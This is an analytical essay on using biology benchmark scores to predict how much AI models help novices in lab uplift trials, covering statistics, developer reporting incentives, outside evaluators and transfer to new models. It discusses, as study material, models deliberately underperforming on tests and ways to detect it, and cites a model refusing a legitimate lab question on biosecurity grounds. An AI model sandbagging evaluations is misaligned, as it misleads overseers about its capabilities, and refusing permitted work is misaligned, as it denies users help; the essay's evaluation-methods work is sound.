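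In the six-model example, the measured abilities have a variance of 0.875. If each has a standard error of 0.2, the reliability ratio is 0.95 and the fitted slope is only about 5% too flat. With a standard error of 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.71, and the true slope would be about 0.33 rather than the fitted 0.23.

How much the curve flattens depends as much on the spread of the models' abilities as on the precision of the benchmark. If a study tested only frontier models whose true abilities had a standard deviation of 0.3, a standard error of 0.2 would give a ratio of 0.69. The benchmark that hardly affected the first curve would make this one 31% too flat, and the team might conclude that better models no longer help people more.

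Researchers can correct the slope by dividing it by the reliability ratio, which they usually estimate by measuring some subjects twice. For a benchmark, the second measurement should use a different set of questions, so that the ratio also reflects error from the choice of questions.

The correction adds uncertainty. In Berglund's insulin example, the uncorrected slope was −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to −0.39. After a correction based on repeat measurements of only 2% of participants, it was −0.57, with an interval from −0.78 to −0.36. The correction also assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome. That assumption would fail if the benchmark questions were also the human tasks, since a badly written question could distort both results.

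The correction is unnecessary for testing whether the slope differs from zero. It is also unnecessary for predicting a new model's uplift from an equally noisy score, provided the model resembles those in the fit. But the next flagship model will usually be stronger than all of them, and the uncorrected slope, which is too flat, will then tend to predict too little uplift. A safety assessment should therefore include the prediction from the corrected slope.

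### Medicine's tests for surrogates

Medical researchers often replace a slow outcome with a faster one, called a surrogate endpoint. For example, a cancer trial may measure the time until the disease progresses instead of the time until death. A benchmark score would be a surrogate for uplift, so the methods for validating surrogates may offer standards to use here.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as valid if testing whether a treatment has any effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Buyse and colleagues list four criteria for checking this: the treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the true outcome, the surrogate is related to the true outcome, and the treatment provides no further information about the true outcome once the surrogate is known.

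For benchmarks, the treatment is the model that a participant receives, so the last criterion means that models with the same score give the same uplift (τ = 0). A trial can test this by including pairs of models with similar scores. However, a trial can miss a real difference within a pair, and the smallest trials would pass most easily. Requiring a significant effect on the true outcome is too strict. The Active Site trial's results were compatible with a sizeable benefit, but validation would have to stop there because the uplift was not significant. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

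Buyse and colleagues proposed measuring the strength of the relationship instead. They compared each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true outcome across many trials, and calculated a trial-level *R*². A value of 1 means the first effect predicts the second perfectly. For ovarian cancer, the effect on time to progression predicted the effect on survival with an *R*² of about 0.94. For an eye disease, the effect on vision after six months predicted the effect after a year with an *R*² of 0.69, which they considered too low.

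The equivalent for benchmarks is to compare differences in score between models with differences in uplift. The *R*² of 0.53 in the six-model example is a rough version of this because it isn't corrected for sampling error. Some researchers use fixed cut-offs, and *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* generally required an *R*² of at least 0.6. The invented benchmark would fail that test, but with six models the 95% interval for *R*² runs from 0 to about 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the benchmark meets the cut-off. *R*² also depends on which models the team includes. With the same slope and scatter but half the range of ability, it would fall from 0.53 to 0.22, and adding a very weak model could raise it. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, also doubt that one cut-off can suit every context.

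*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) introduced a measure that is easier to interpret. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the true outcome. It lies where the edge of the prediction interval crosses zero (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020, *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*).

For a benchmark, this would be the lowest ability at which the whole prediction interval lies above zero uplift. The six-model example has no such point. The lower edge of the interval never rises above −0.10, however able the new model is, because the uncertainty grows faster than the prediction. If six more models with the same abilities had given the same results, the threshold would be at about 0.85. But a developer may want to know whether a new model will give more uplift than its predecessor,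 and that is much harder to predict. Even with twelve models, predicting it would require the new model to be about 3.7 units more able than its predecessor, which is more than the whole range tested.

A safety decision also depends on the upper edge of the interval. Drug regulators need the lower edge to be above zero so that they don't approve a treatment that doesn't work, but a developer worried about missing a dangerous gain needs the upper edge to be below the largest acceptable uplift. If that limit were a tripling of the odds, the developer could use the six-model curve to clear only models with an ability below about 0.5, even though the fitted line doesn't reach a tripling until an ability of about 3.4. Vaccaro and colleagues apply similar reasoning to single trials, and want researchers who find no significant uplift to use equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies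 within limits set in advance.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

In medicine, each patient has their own value of the surrogate, so researchers can check whether patients whose cancer progresses later also live longer. A benchmark score is the same for everyone in an arm because it measures the model. Uplift studies therefore lack one of medicine's two main kinds of statistical evidence for a surrogate, its association with the outcome in individual people. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* ranks that association above biological plausibility and below agreement between effects on the surrogate and the outcome across randomised trials. For most biology benchmarks, the argument that scores predict uplift is still based on plausibility.

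Models are also less independent than medical trials. Two models from one developer may share training data, post-training and a style of explanation, so if one is more helpful than its score predicts, the other probably is too. Suppose a study has three models from each of two developers, and deviations from the curve correlate at 0.5 between models from the same developer. Ignoring sampling error, the six models would estimate the height of the curve only as precisely as three independent models.

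A hierarchical fit can include a term for each developer, but two or three developers are too few to estimate how much developers differ. Choosing models from more developers helps more than refining the statistics. Buyse and colleagues argue similarly for combining varied trials, because a relationship that holds across different patients and treatments deserves more confidence.

Four ovarian cancer trials were too few for their method, so they treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units and obtained 50 data points. An uplift study can't gain data points this way, because splitting a model's arm between laboratories would show whether uplift varies by site but wouldn't add any models.

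### Checks to fix in advance

Before anyone sees the uplift results, the team should write down the ability scale, the shape of the curve, the models to include, the assumptions about τ and the tests the curve has to pass. With so few points, trying several versions and keeping the one that fits best would almost guarantee a curve that looks better than it is.

One standard test is to leave out each model in turn, fit the curve to the others and predict the missing result. In the six-model example, the root-mean-square error of these predictions is 0.27. Using the average uplift of the other five models as the prediction gives an error of 0.33, so the benchmark improves the predictions only a little. All six results fall inside their 95% prediction intervals, but this is weak evidence that the curve predicts well because the intervals are so wide. The team should therefore judge the curve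 by the size of its errors as well as by how often its intervals contain the result.

Most of these tests predict uplift for a model whose benchmark score falls between those of other models, but a developer usually wants to predict it for a model that scores higher than all of them. Leaving out the strongest model is closer to that task. A curve fitted to the other five predicts an odds ratio of 2.0 for it, and the trial found 1.8, but one close prediction could easily be luck. If several models come from one developer, the team should also leave out all of them together. Otherwise, a similar model left in the fit can make the prediction look more accurate than it would be for a new developer's model.

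The curve should also predict uplift better than release date alone does. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any benchmark will appear to predict uplift, and release dates are known without running one. Suppose the six models, from weakest to strongest, came out in months 0, 8, 5, 14, 20 and 24. A straight line fitted to uplift against release date has a leave-one-out error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for the benchmark curve. The benchmark reduces the error by about 8%, which is far too little to distinguish from chance with six models.

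Release date and ability correlate at 0.96 in this example, so the two forecasts will be nearly the same. To make the comparison informative, the trial needs models that break this pattern, such as a small model released recently or an older one that was unusually strong for its time. If people gain little from a new but weak model, that result will fit the forecast based on the benchmark better than the one based on release date.

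## Who runs the trials and what gets reported

A calibration curve can mislead even if every trial behind it was sound, because it is fitted only to trials that someone chose to run and publish. In biology uplift research, AI developers have made most of those choices, and they have a commercial interest in the results.

### How developers' reports can bias the curve

Developers mostly run uplift trials on models they suspect are dangerous. Anthropic, for instance, skips them for some models that don't push the frontier. The published results therefore cover a narrow range of capability, which makes the estimated slope of uplift against benchmark score imprecise. Choosing models by benchmark score doesn't bias a straight-line fit, but choosing them because early testers found them unusually helpful will make the fit predict too much uplift for other models with the same scores.

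Developers can also leave results unpublished. Outsiders don't know how many trials a company has run, so they can't tell how many are missing. Some published results omit the numbers needed for a fit. Of the nine public studies of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four give no sample size and only one released its data. Without sample sizes, analysts have to weight every result equally, even though a trial with 8 people per arm has ten times the sampling variance of one with 80.

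Private tasks and marking schemes make it hard to check whether two trials measured the same thing. If a developer makes the task harder between releases, the new model may look less helpful than the old one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says that companies often rely on proprietary tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. It tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological risk but concluded that the available evidence was too limited.

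A developer may also choose the outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a trial has five tasks and measures success, speed and the furthest step reached on each, which makes 15 outcomes. If the model had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup> ≈ 54%.

Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a team that can pick its headline afterwards will still find one far too often.

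Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that some developers report results only for models with safeguards, which can make a model seem less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed the safeguards.

### Incentives in both directions

A finding of low uplift makes a model easier to release and could save its developer months of work. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that Anthropic and other companies have adopted policies under which test results determine a model's risk level. If the risk is too high, the company promises not to release the model until it has sufficient safeguards.

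Developers can also benefit from reporting high uplift, because it justifies safeguards that inconvenience paying customers and it advertises the model's ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID. The warning also signalled to potential customers that the model was good at biology.

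Because these incentives conflict, readers can't correct for them by adjusting every published figure in the same direction. The direction of the bias may change between companies or from one release to the next.

### What missing results do to the slope

In an invented example, six models score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on a benchmark, and trials find that they raise success rates by 1, 6, 3, 12, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively. The table shows the straight line researchers would fit if only some of these results were public.

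| Published results | Slope per benchmark point | Predicted uplift at a score of 20% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.24 | 1.4 points | 16.0 points |
| All but the two lowest uplifts | 0.18 | 4.4 points | 15.2 points |
| All but the two highest uplifts | 0.14 | 2.0 points | 10.6 points |
| Only models scoring 50% or more | 0.15 | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |

Leaving out the two lowest results makes the slope about a quarter too flat. This exaggerates the danger from weak models but makes the prediction for a new model that scores 80% slightly too low. Leaving out the two highest results is much worse for safety, because it lowers the prediction for the new model by about a third.

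The direction of the error depends on which models' results are missing. If only the disappointing result for the model that scored 60% were missing, the slope would rise to 0.28. Testing only the three strongest models gives a flatter slope in this example, but mostly by chance. The more general problem with testing only those three is that the slope's standard error would be about three times as large as with all six models and the same scatter.

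### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to run some trials themselves. They have the versions without safety filters, and they can test a model early enough for the result to affect the decision to release it. Outsiders need the company's permission to use those versions or test a model before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Its external assessments of GPT-5 covered "wet lab planning feasibility", which suggests a test of plans rather than of people doing laboratory work.

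Developers also have security reasons to withhold details. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as computing power and training details, is commercially sensitive.

These reasons justify withholding transcripts, marking schemes and successful plans. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the number of people in each arm and the number who succeeded. An attacker might use those figures to judge which model is worth trying, but could do the same with the uplift ratios that Anthropic already publishes, and could not learn how to do the task from either.

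### What STREAM requires

STREAM (2025) lists what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is meant to help assess, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and how the results are interpreted. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

To get full marks, a developer must report the exact model version, which safeguards were active, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It must also state which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. It can omit hazardous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

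These rules would solve many of the problems with the horizontal axis of a calibration curve. For uplift, *STREAM (ChemBio)* has only an appendix of provisional advice, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. It recommends that researchers report:

- how they designed the task and recruited participants
- what AI training participants received
- which models they could use, and with what safeguards
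- what the study had enough power to show
- how the team discouraged cheating.

The reporting guidance in the appendix doesn't include the number of successes in each arm. For more detail, it refers researchers to existing standards such as CONSORT, which covers the reporting of clinical trials.

Even if developers complied fully with STREAM, the curve could still be biased. STREAM grades how well an evaluation is reported, not how well it is designed, so a badly designed test can get full marks. It also applies only to evaluations that appear in the model report, so a developer loses no points by leaving one out.

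### Safeguards and funding in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues registered the Active Site trial on AsPredicted, a public website for study plans, before participants began. They registered the full analysis plan after the trial had started but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. An independent statistician assigned participants using random numbers from a public service and set the draw times in advance, so outsiders can check that nobody repeated the draw until it gave a convenient result. The team also published its analysis code and the number of successes in each arm.

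Registration made the team's changes to its methods visible. The original plan specified a statistical test that is unreliable when successes are rare, and the team replaced it with an exact test in the later plan.

The study's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, and two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised their publication. The Forum's representative therefore took part in deciding whether to publish results that affected its members.

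The board did let the team publish a main result that found no significant benefit from AI. This is only weak evidence that it would have allowed an alarming one, because a finding of low uplift helps companies that want to release models. In future trials, funders could still advise on the design, while people without financial ties to the developers decide what is too hazardous to publish.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

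In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

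The terms for biology are weaker. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but as an evaluator in the lowest of three tiers, it investigates narrow questions and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. The review is not a new trial, although SecureBio could ask for the arm sizes and success counts that Anthropic's reports have left out. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to work with third parties on larger human-run evaluations and independent risk assessments.

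OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November, but none of their assignments includes uplift trials in biology. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

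Publication rights also vary. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

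Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

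Similar limits would seriously weaken a review of uplift trials. An evaluator who sees only approved documents and staff could check a published trial thoroughly but might never hear about one the company abandoned.

The US government has added some pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. These assessments may improve general oversight, but an assessor can check whether the controls work without examining how much the company's models help people in a laboratory.

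### A minimum public record

Developers could make their trials usable for calibration by publishing a short record of each one, including those that found no effect.

| Item | What to publish | Why a fit needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model configuration | Exact version, reasoning setting, tools and safeguards | Links the uplift to a single dose |
| Scores | Benchmark results for that configuration, with their error | Places the model on the horizontal axis |
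| Arm sizes | People assigned to each arm, and people who finished | Determines the sampling error |
| Raw success counts | Successes on each task in each arm | Allows any measure of uplift |
| Task identifiers | A code for each version of the task and marking scheme | Shows which trials used the same task |
| Protocol date | Dates of registration and of every change | Shows which outcomes the team chose in advance |

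The developer can identify a task without revealing it by publishing only a hash of the task document, a short code that in practice changes whenever the text changes. Two trials with the same hash used the same written task, and an auditor with access to the document can confirm that it matches the hash.

The Active Site trial already provides most of this record. The main exception is that participants could choose among models, so the success counts don't correspond to a single configuration with one score.

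### Pooled funding, government institutes or a registry

Pooled funding from AI companies would pay for trials that no single developer wants to run, such as one that compares weak and strong models from several companies. The Frontier Model Forum's grant to Active Site is a small example of such funding. The main danger is that companies stop paying after an unwelcome result. They could reduce this risk by committing money for several waves in advance and letting the trial team choose the models.

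Government institutes have no model to sell and are better placed to handle hazardous material. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated the chemical and biological capabilities of the company's models for more than a year. But the agreements behind these evaluations are voluntary, so a developer could withdraw, and an institute may have its own reasons to keep results secret. Testing a model's capabilities is also much easier to organise than a trial with hundreds of people.

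A confidential registry would cost far less because it would record trials without running them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes host one, with restricted access to protocols and an independent review of the methods before data collection. They also want institutes to keep secure registries of results and combine data from different developers. There is some precedent for competitors sharing sensitive material with the same outside body. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies.

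Outsiders can also explain how confidential evidence affected their conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on this evidence. A registry's reviewers could do the same for an uplift trial whose tasks have to stay secret.

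Even limited disclosure from a registry would improve the curve. In the example with six models, suppose the developer hid the two lowest results, but the registry listed trials at scores of 20% and 40%, each with an uplift between 0 and 5 points. Setting both uplifts to 2.5 points would give a slope of 0.22, compared with 0.18 from the published trials alone and 0.24 from all six.

Developers could leave a trial out of the registry, so registration would have to be a condition of funding, of access to other companies' data, or of using the result in a public safety claim. Auditors could then look for missing trials by comparing the registry with company spending and ethics approvals. It makes sense to start with the registry, because it is cheap and would cover the trials that developers already run, and to use pooled funding for the comparisons between companies that no developer can run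 alone.

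## Whether the curve holds for new model generations

Even a curve built from complete and openly reported trials describes only the models and people in those trials. How far developers can use it for later models depends on whether a new model's benchmark score falls between the tested models' scores or beyond them.

### Between the tested models and beyond them

Suppose a trial has tested models with abilities of 0.5 and 1.5, and a new model has an ability of 1.0. If uplift never falls as ability rises, the new model's uplift should lie between those of the tested models, whatever the shape of the curve, apart from sampling error. For a model with an ability of 2.5, the trial sets only a lower limit on uplift, and the upper limit depends entirely on the curve shape the designer chose.

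A new model can also fall outside the tested range without scoring higher than the tested models. It may be able to run code or use tools that no tested model could, or it may combine familiar features in a new way. If the low-scoring models in a trial read photographs badly and the high-scoring ones read them well, a low-scoring model that reads them well is outside the range, even though the trial covered both its score and its skill with photographs. Designers should record the tested range as a list of features as well as an interval of scores.

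### When the score stops measuring the dose

SecureBio found that one pre-release model beat every expert score on its static biology tests, and Epoch AI notes that the publicly described benchmarks have all saturated rapidly. Near the ceiling, a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimate of ability. On a 300-question test, the standard error of the log odds is 0.12 at a score of 60% but 0.34 at 97%. Two model generations can therefore appear to have the same dose, measured by benchmark score, while one gives far more uplift.

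A harder test would separate the models again. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on complete plans for molecular cloning, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. A designer who switches to such a test also has to run the models from earlier trials on it.

Training aimed at a benchmark causes the opposite error. If a developer trains a model on questions that resemble a popular test, its score can rise without the model becoming more helpful, and the curve then predicts too much uplift. Memorised facts can have a similar effect. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that language models' recent success at predicting protein structures comes from remembering training data. The designer can check for these effects with private questions written after the model's training ended. If a model gains 12 points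 on the public test and only 3 on the private one, the designer should use the private result.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse than it can. The effect on the curve depends on where it holds back:

- **Only on the benchmark:** the curve predicts too little uplift, which is the most dangerous error for a release decision.
- **Only in the trial:** measured uplift is too low, and the error carries over into predictions for later models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this as one possible reason for the reported dip at Opus 4.6.
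- **In both:** the model looks weak and seems to help little, so its result may lie right on the curve and attract no attention.

The pattern of wrong answers can reveal some underperformance. A model that can answer hard questions should rarely miss easy ones. If item response theory gives it a 99% chance on each of 100 easy questions, it should miss about one, and ten misses would need an explanation. A model that failed only hard questions would pass this check, so testers should also rewrite benchmark questions in the style of ordinary users' requests. A much higher score on the rewritten version would suggest that the model had recognised the original format. The developer can also briefly train the model on correct answers to similar questions. If its score rises by more than such training usually adds, it probably had the ability already.

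None of these checks covers the trial itself. To check it, the team could resend some participants' questions to the same model in sessions that don't resemble a study and compare the answers.

### New kinds of help and more skilled users

A curve can also fail because models help people in new ways. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the number of images a participant uploaded and success at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). A later model that is much better at reading photographs of failed experiments could provide more uplift with the same score on a text-only benchmark.

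Agents affect how much work the user has to do, as well as the quality of the answers. A chatbot helps with a design only if the user asks about it, whereas an agent can work through the files and return a finished design. Laboratory robots also remove some of the manual work. The best way to measure the effect of such a change is to test the same model with and without the new form of help, so that the benchmark score stays fixed.

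OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life sciences research, only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) lists assistance with real laboratory work among the model's uses. A curve based on novices using general chatbots can't predict from this model's benchmark score how much it would help a professional biologist.

Users also change, and after another two years of using models they may get more help from old and new ones alike. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with more experience of language models did not gain significantly more from them at cell culture (*p* = 0.12). But the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference, and everyone had received the same AI training.

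### When a better score goes with less help

The most serious failure is the surrogate paradox. In medicine, this happens when a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with a better outcome, but patients do no better or even do worse. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. These heartbeats predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on placebo.

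An AI model that scores higher than its predecessor may also have changed in another way that directly affects users. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. A molecular biologist graded Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and its safeguard notice described it as "more capable" with "stronger safeguards as a result". This was a single question, but it shows how a stronger model can give a legitimate user less help.

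The gains may also be on questions that users never reach. Suppose a benchmark has 80 advanced questions and 20 basic ones, and a novice needs correct answers to five basic questions in a row.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced questions answered correctly | 50% | 65% |
| Basic questions answered correctly | 95% | 85% |
| Benchmark score | 59% | 69% |
| Chance of five correct basic answers | 77% | 44% |

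The newer model scores ten points higher but is much less likely to help the novice finish the task. A team that tracked the basic questions separately would notice the problem before running a trial.

Finally, if score and uplift rose together only because AI was improving in general, training that raises only the score would leave uplift unchanged.

In the Active Site study, models with expert-level scores brought no significant gain. This resembles the paradox but doesn't establish it, because the interval includes a substantial benefit. Merali's study of office professionals is a clearer example, since their grades did not improve with stronger models.

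### The wrong turn in the cloning task

Some of the best evidence on what a new model generation could change comes from the Active Site chat logs. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the logs and reconstructed what participants did and when. They began with the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them before starting any bench work. Both choices are purely computational, so a model should be able to help.

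Of the 77 participants with models, 60 requested materials. The original study coded 56 of them as having requested the correct materials, yet only 12 succeeded at the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the laboratory notebooks to check which fragments each person used in their last attempt.

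| | Original coding | After checking the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those who seemed to have a chance | 21% | 41% |

More than half of the people who requested materials were therefore using a design that could not work. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, since nobody knows how the others would have done with a correct design. With only 29 people, the 95% interval for that rate is about 26% to 59%.

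These counts cover only the arm with models. The control arm did slightly better at cloning (18% against 16%), so bad advice may have cancelled out a benefit the models would otherwise have brought. Or novices may find the choice equally hard without a model. Checking the control arm's notebooks in the same way would help show which explanation is right.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when prompts were poorly written. *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the models in the trial gave less help than a current text-based model could have.

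The finding about poor prompts is especially important for calibration because experts write most benchmark questions. A new model could be far better than older ones at understanding a confused novice without scoring any higher, and a curve fitted to the older models would then underestimate its uplift.

### Replaying old questions on new models

Any team with saved chat logs can ask a new model the same questions and grade its answers. This takes days and needs no new participants, but it measures only the quality of the advice, not how much it helps people.

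The cloning data allow a rough estimate of what better advice might have achieved. If a model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable design, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the arm with models would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, doubling its success rate to 32%. This estimate ranges from 20% to 46% across the interval for the bench rate.

That estimate assumes that everyone would have followed the better advice. It also assumes that people who chose badly were as skilled at lab work as those who chose well, who may have been more careful or more able. And it leaves out the 17 people who never requested materials, though a better model might have helped them get started.

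A replay also becomes less realistic as the conversation goes on, because a participant's later questions depended on the earlier answers. With a better first answer, they might have asked something else or gone straight to the laboratory. The opening question of each conversation is therefore the fairest one to replay.

Testing new models only on questions the old models got wrong would exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 70% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The new model will answer about 70% of the old one's failures correctly, which looks like a large improvement even though the two are equally good. The team should instead replay a random sample of all the questions on both models.

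A system that answers individual questions correctly may still fail to produce a workable plan, as Sivakumar and colleagues found. In one task, systems had to design a set of DNA constructs for an experiment. Of 39 submitted sets, 38 had all four basic constructs right, but none included a fifth that the experiment needed as a control. A replay with a separate question for each of the four constructs would have given nearly perfect scores.

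The same study shows that counting a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds can overstate how much a model helps a novice. On tasks that asked for a complete laboratory protocol, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27% of single attempts but solved 72% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. A simulator identified the successful plans. A novice with ten plausible plans has no such check and may need days of laboratory work to discover that one is wrong.

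A better intermediate test would have new novices do only the design step, on a computer, with the new model. It would take hours instead of eight weeks and show whether people ask for the right advice and follow it. The team would have to use new fragments, because Rodriguez and colleagues published the correct answer and later models may learn it in training.

### When manual work becomes the limit

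The cloning figures also show how a curve could flatten. Among people who requested materials, the success rate was the share with a workable design multiplied by the success rate at the bench:

29/60 × 12/29 ≈ 0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 0.20.

If a new model made every design workable, the success rate would rise to 41%. After that, better designs would not raise it further unless the model also helped with the lab work. A curve fitted while designs were improving would keep rising past that point and overestimate uplift.

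How firm that limit is depends on how quickly people learn manual skills. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn basic techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing new ones takes years. These estimates are the judgements of SecureBio scientists, not trial results, but they fit part of the Active Site data. Without any teaching, most of the control arm passed the pipetting task and just over half kept cells alive.

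If Jia and colleagues are right, the limit depends partly on how long the trial lasts. Uplift may level off in an eight-week trial where it would still be rising in a six-month trial. The limit matters less to someone who can pay others to do the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues, in another passage quoted by Turner, write that if hands-on skill is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity should focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract research companies or remotely operated laboratories. A curve for novices wouldn't measure either threat.

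### The case for transfer and the case against it

The best argument for applying a curve to a new generation is that model abilities tend to improve together. A model that does better on several biology tests is likely to give better advice on related problems that the tests don't cover. Progress has also been fairly smooth in some fields, as in the persuasion studies. And people change more slowly than models, so the next group of novices will probably misunderstand many of the same instructions and make many of the same mistakes at the bench.

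However, abilities have improved together partly because developers trained general models on a broad mix of data. Specialised models and training aimed at particular tests could weaken that link. Smooth progress on single steps can also produce a sudden jump in the success rate of complete projects. Suppose a plan works only if ten independent decisions are all right. If a model gets each decision right 88% of the time, 28% of its plans will work, close to GPT-6 Astra's success rate on protocols. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, 60% will work.

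The curve may also shift even if people stay the same. Novices' manual skills may not change, but they matter more once the advice is good, and the new model may remove the obstacle that shaped the old curve.

The curve is reasonable evidence of a new model's uplift if the model's benchmark score falls within the tested range and it offers the same kind of help as the models tested. If the next model scores just beyond that range, the curve can help researchers plan a trial but can't show that a trial is unnecessary.

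### Predicting each generation before its trial

The most direct test of a curve is to publish a prediction for each new model generation before its trial and score the prediction afterwards. The prediction should include the success rate in every arm, the uplift and a 95% interval. It should also name the benchmark version and model configuration, so that nobody can change the dose after seeing the result.

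Experts and superforecasters have already forecast the results of an uplift trial by Active Site, which contacted the Forecasting Research Institute about it in August 2025, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They greatly overestimated how many people with models would complete the core tasks, but the uplift ratio they forecast, 2.25, lies inside the trial's wide interval. Forecasts of success rates and forecasts of uplift therefore need separate scores.

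A simple score for a 95% interval from *l* to *u* is

score = (*u* − *l*) + 40 × (distance from the result to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the result falls inside. Lower scores are better, so the rule penalises both vague predictions and misses. For comparison, the team should score two simple rivals in the same way: that the new model gives the same uplift as the last one, and that uplift follows release dates.

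A team also needs rules for starting a new trial before the next scheduled one. Any of these would be a good trigger:

- The upper edge of the prediction interval exceeds the largest uplift the developer considers acceptable.
- The model's ability exceeds that of the strongest tested model by more than a margin set in advance.
- The model offers a form of help that no arm has tested.
- Replayed questions show a clear improvement that the benchmark score does not.
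- The checks for deliberate underperformance suggest that the score is too low.

The acceptable limit has to come from a judgement about risk. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeated trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. With a curve as uncertain as the six-model example, the first trigger would apply to almost every new flagship model, so a developer couldn't skip many trials at first.

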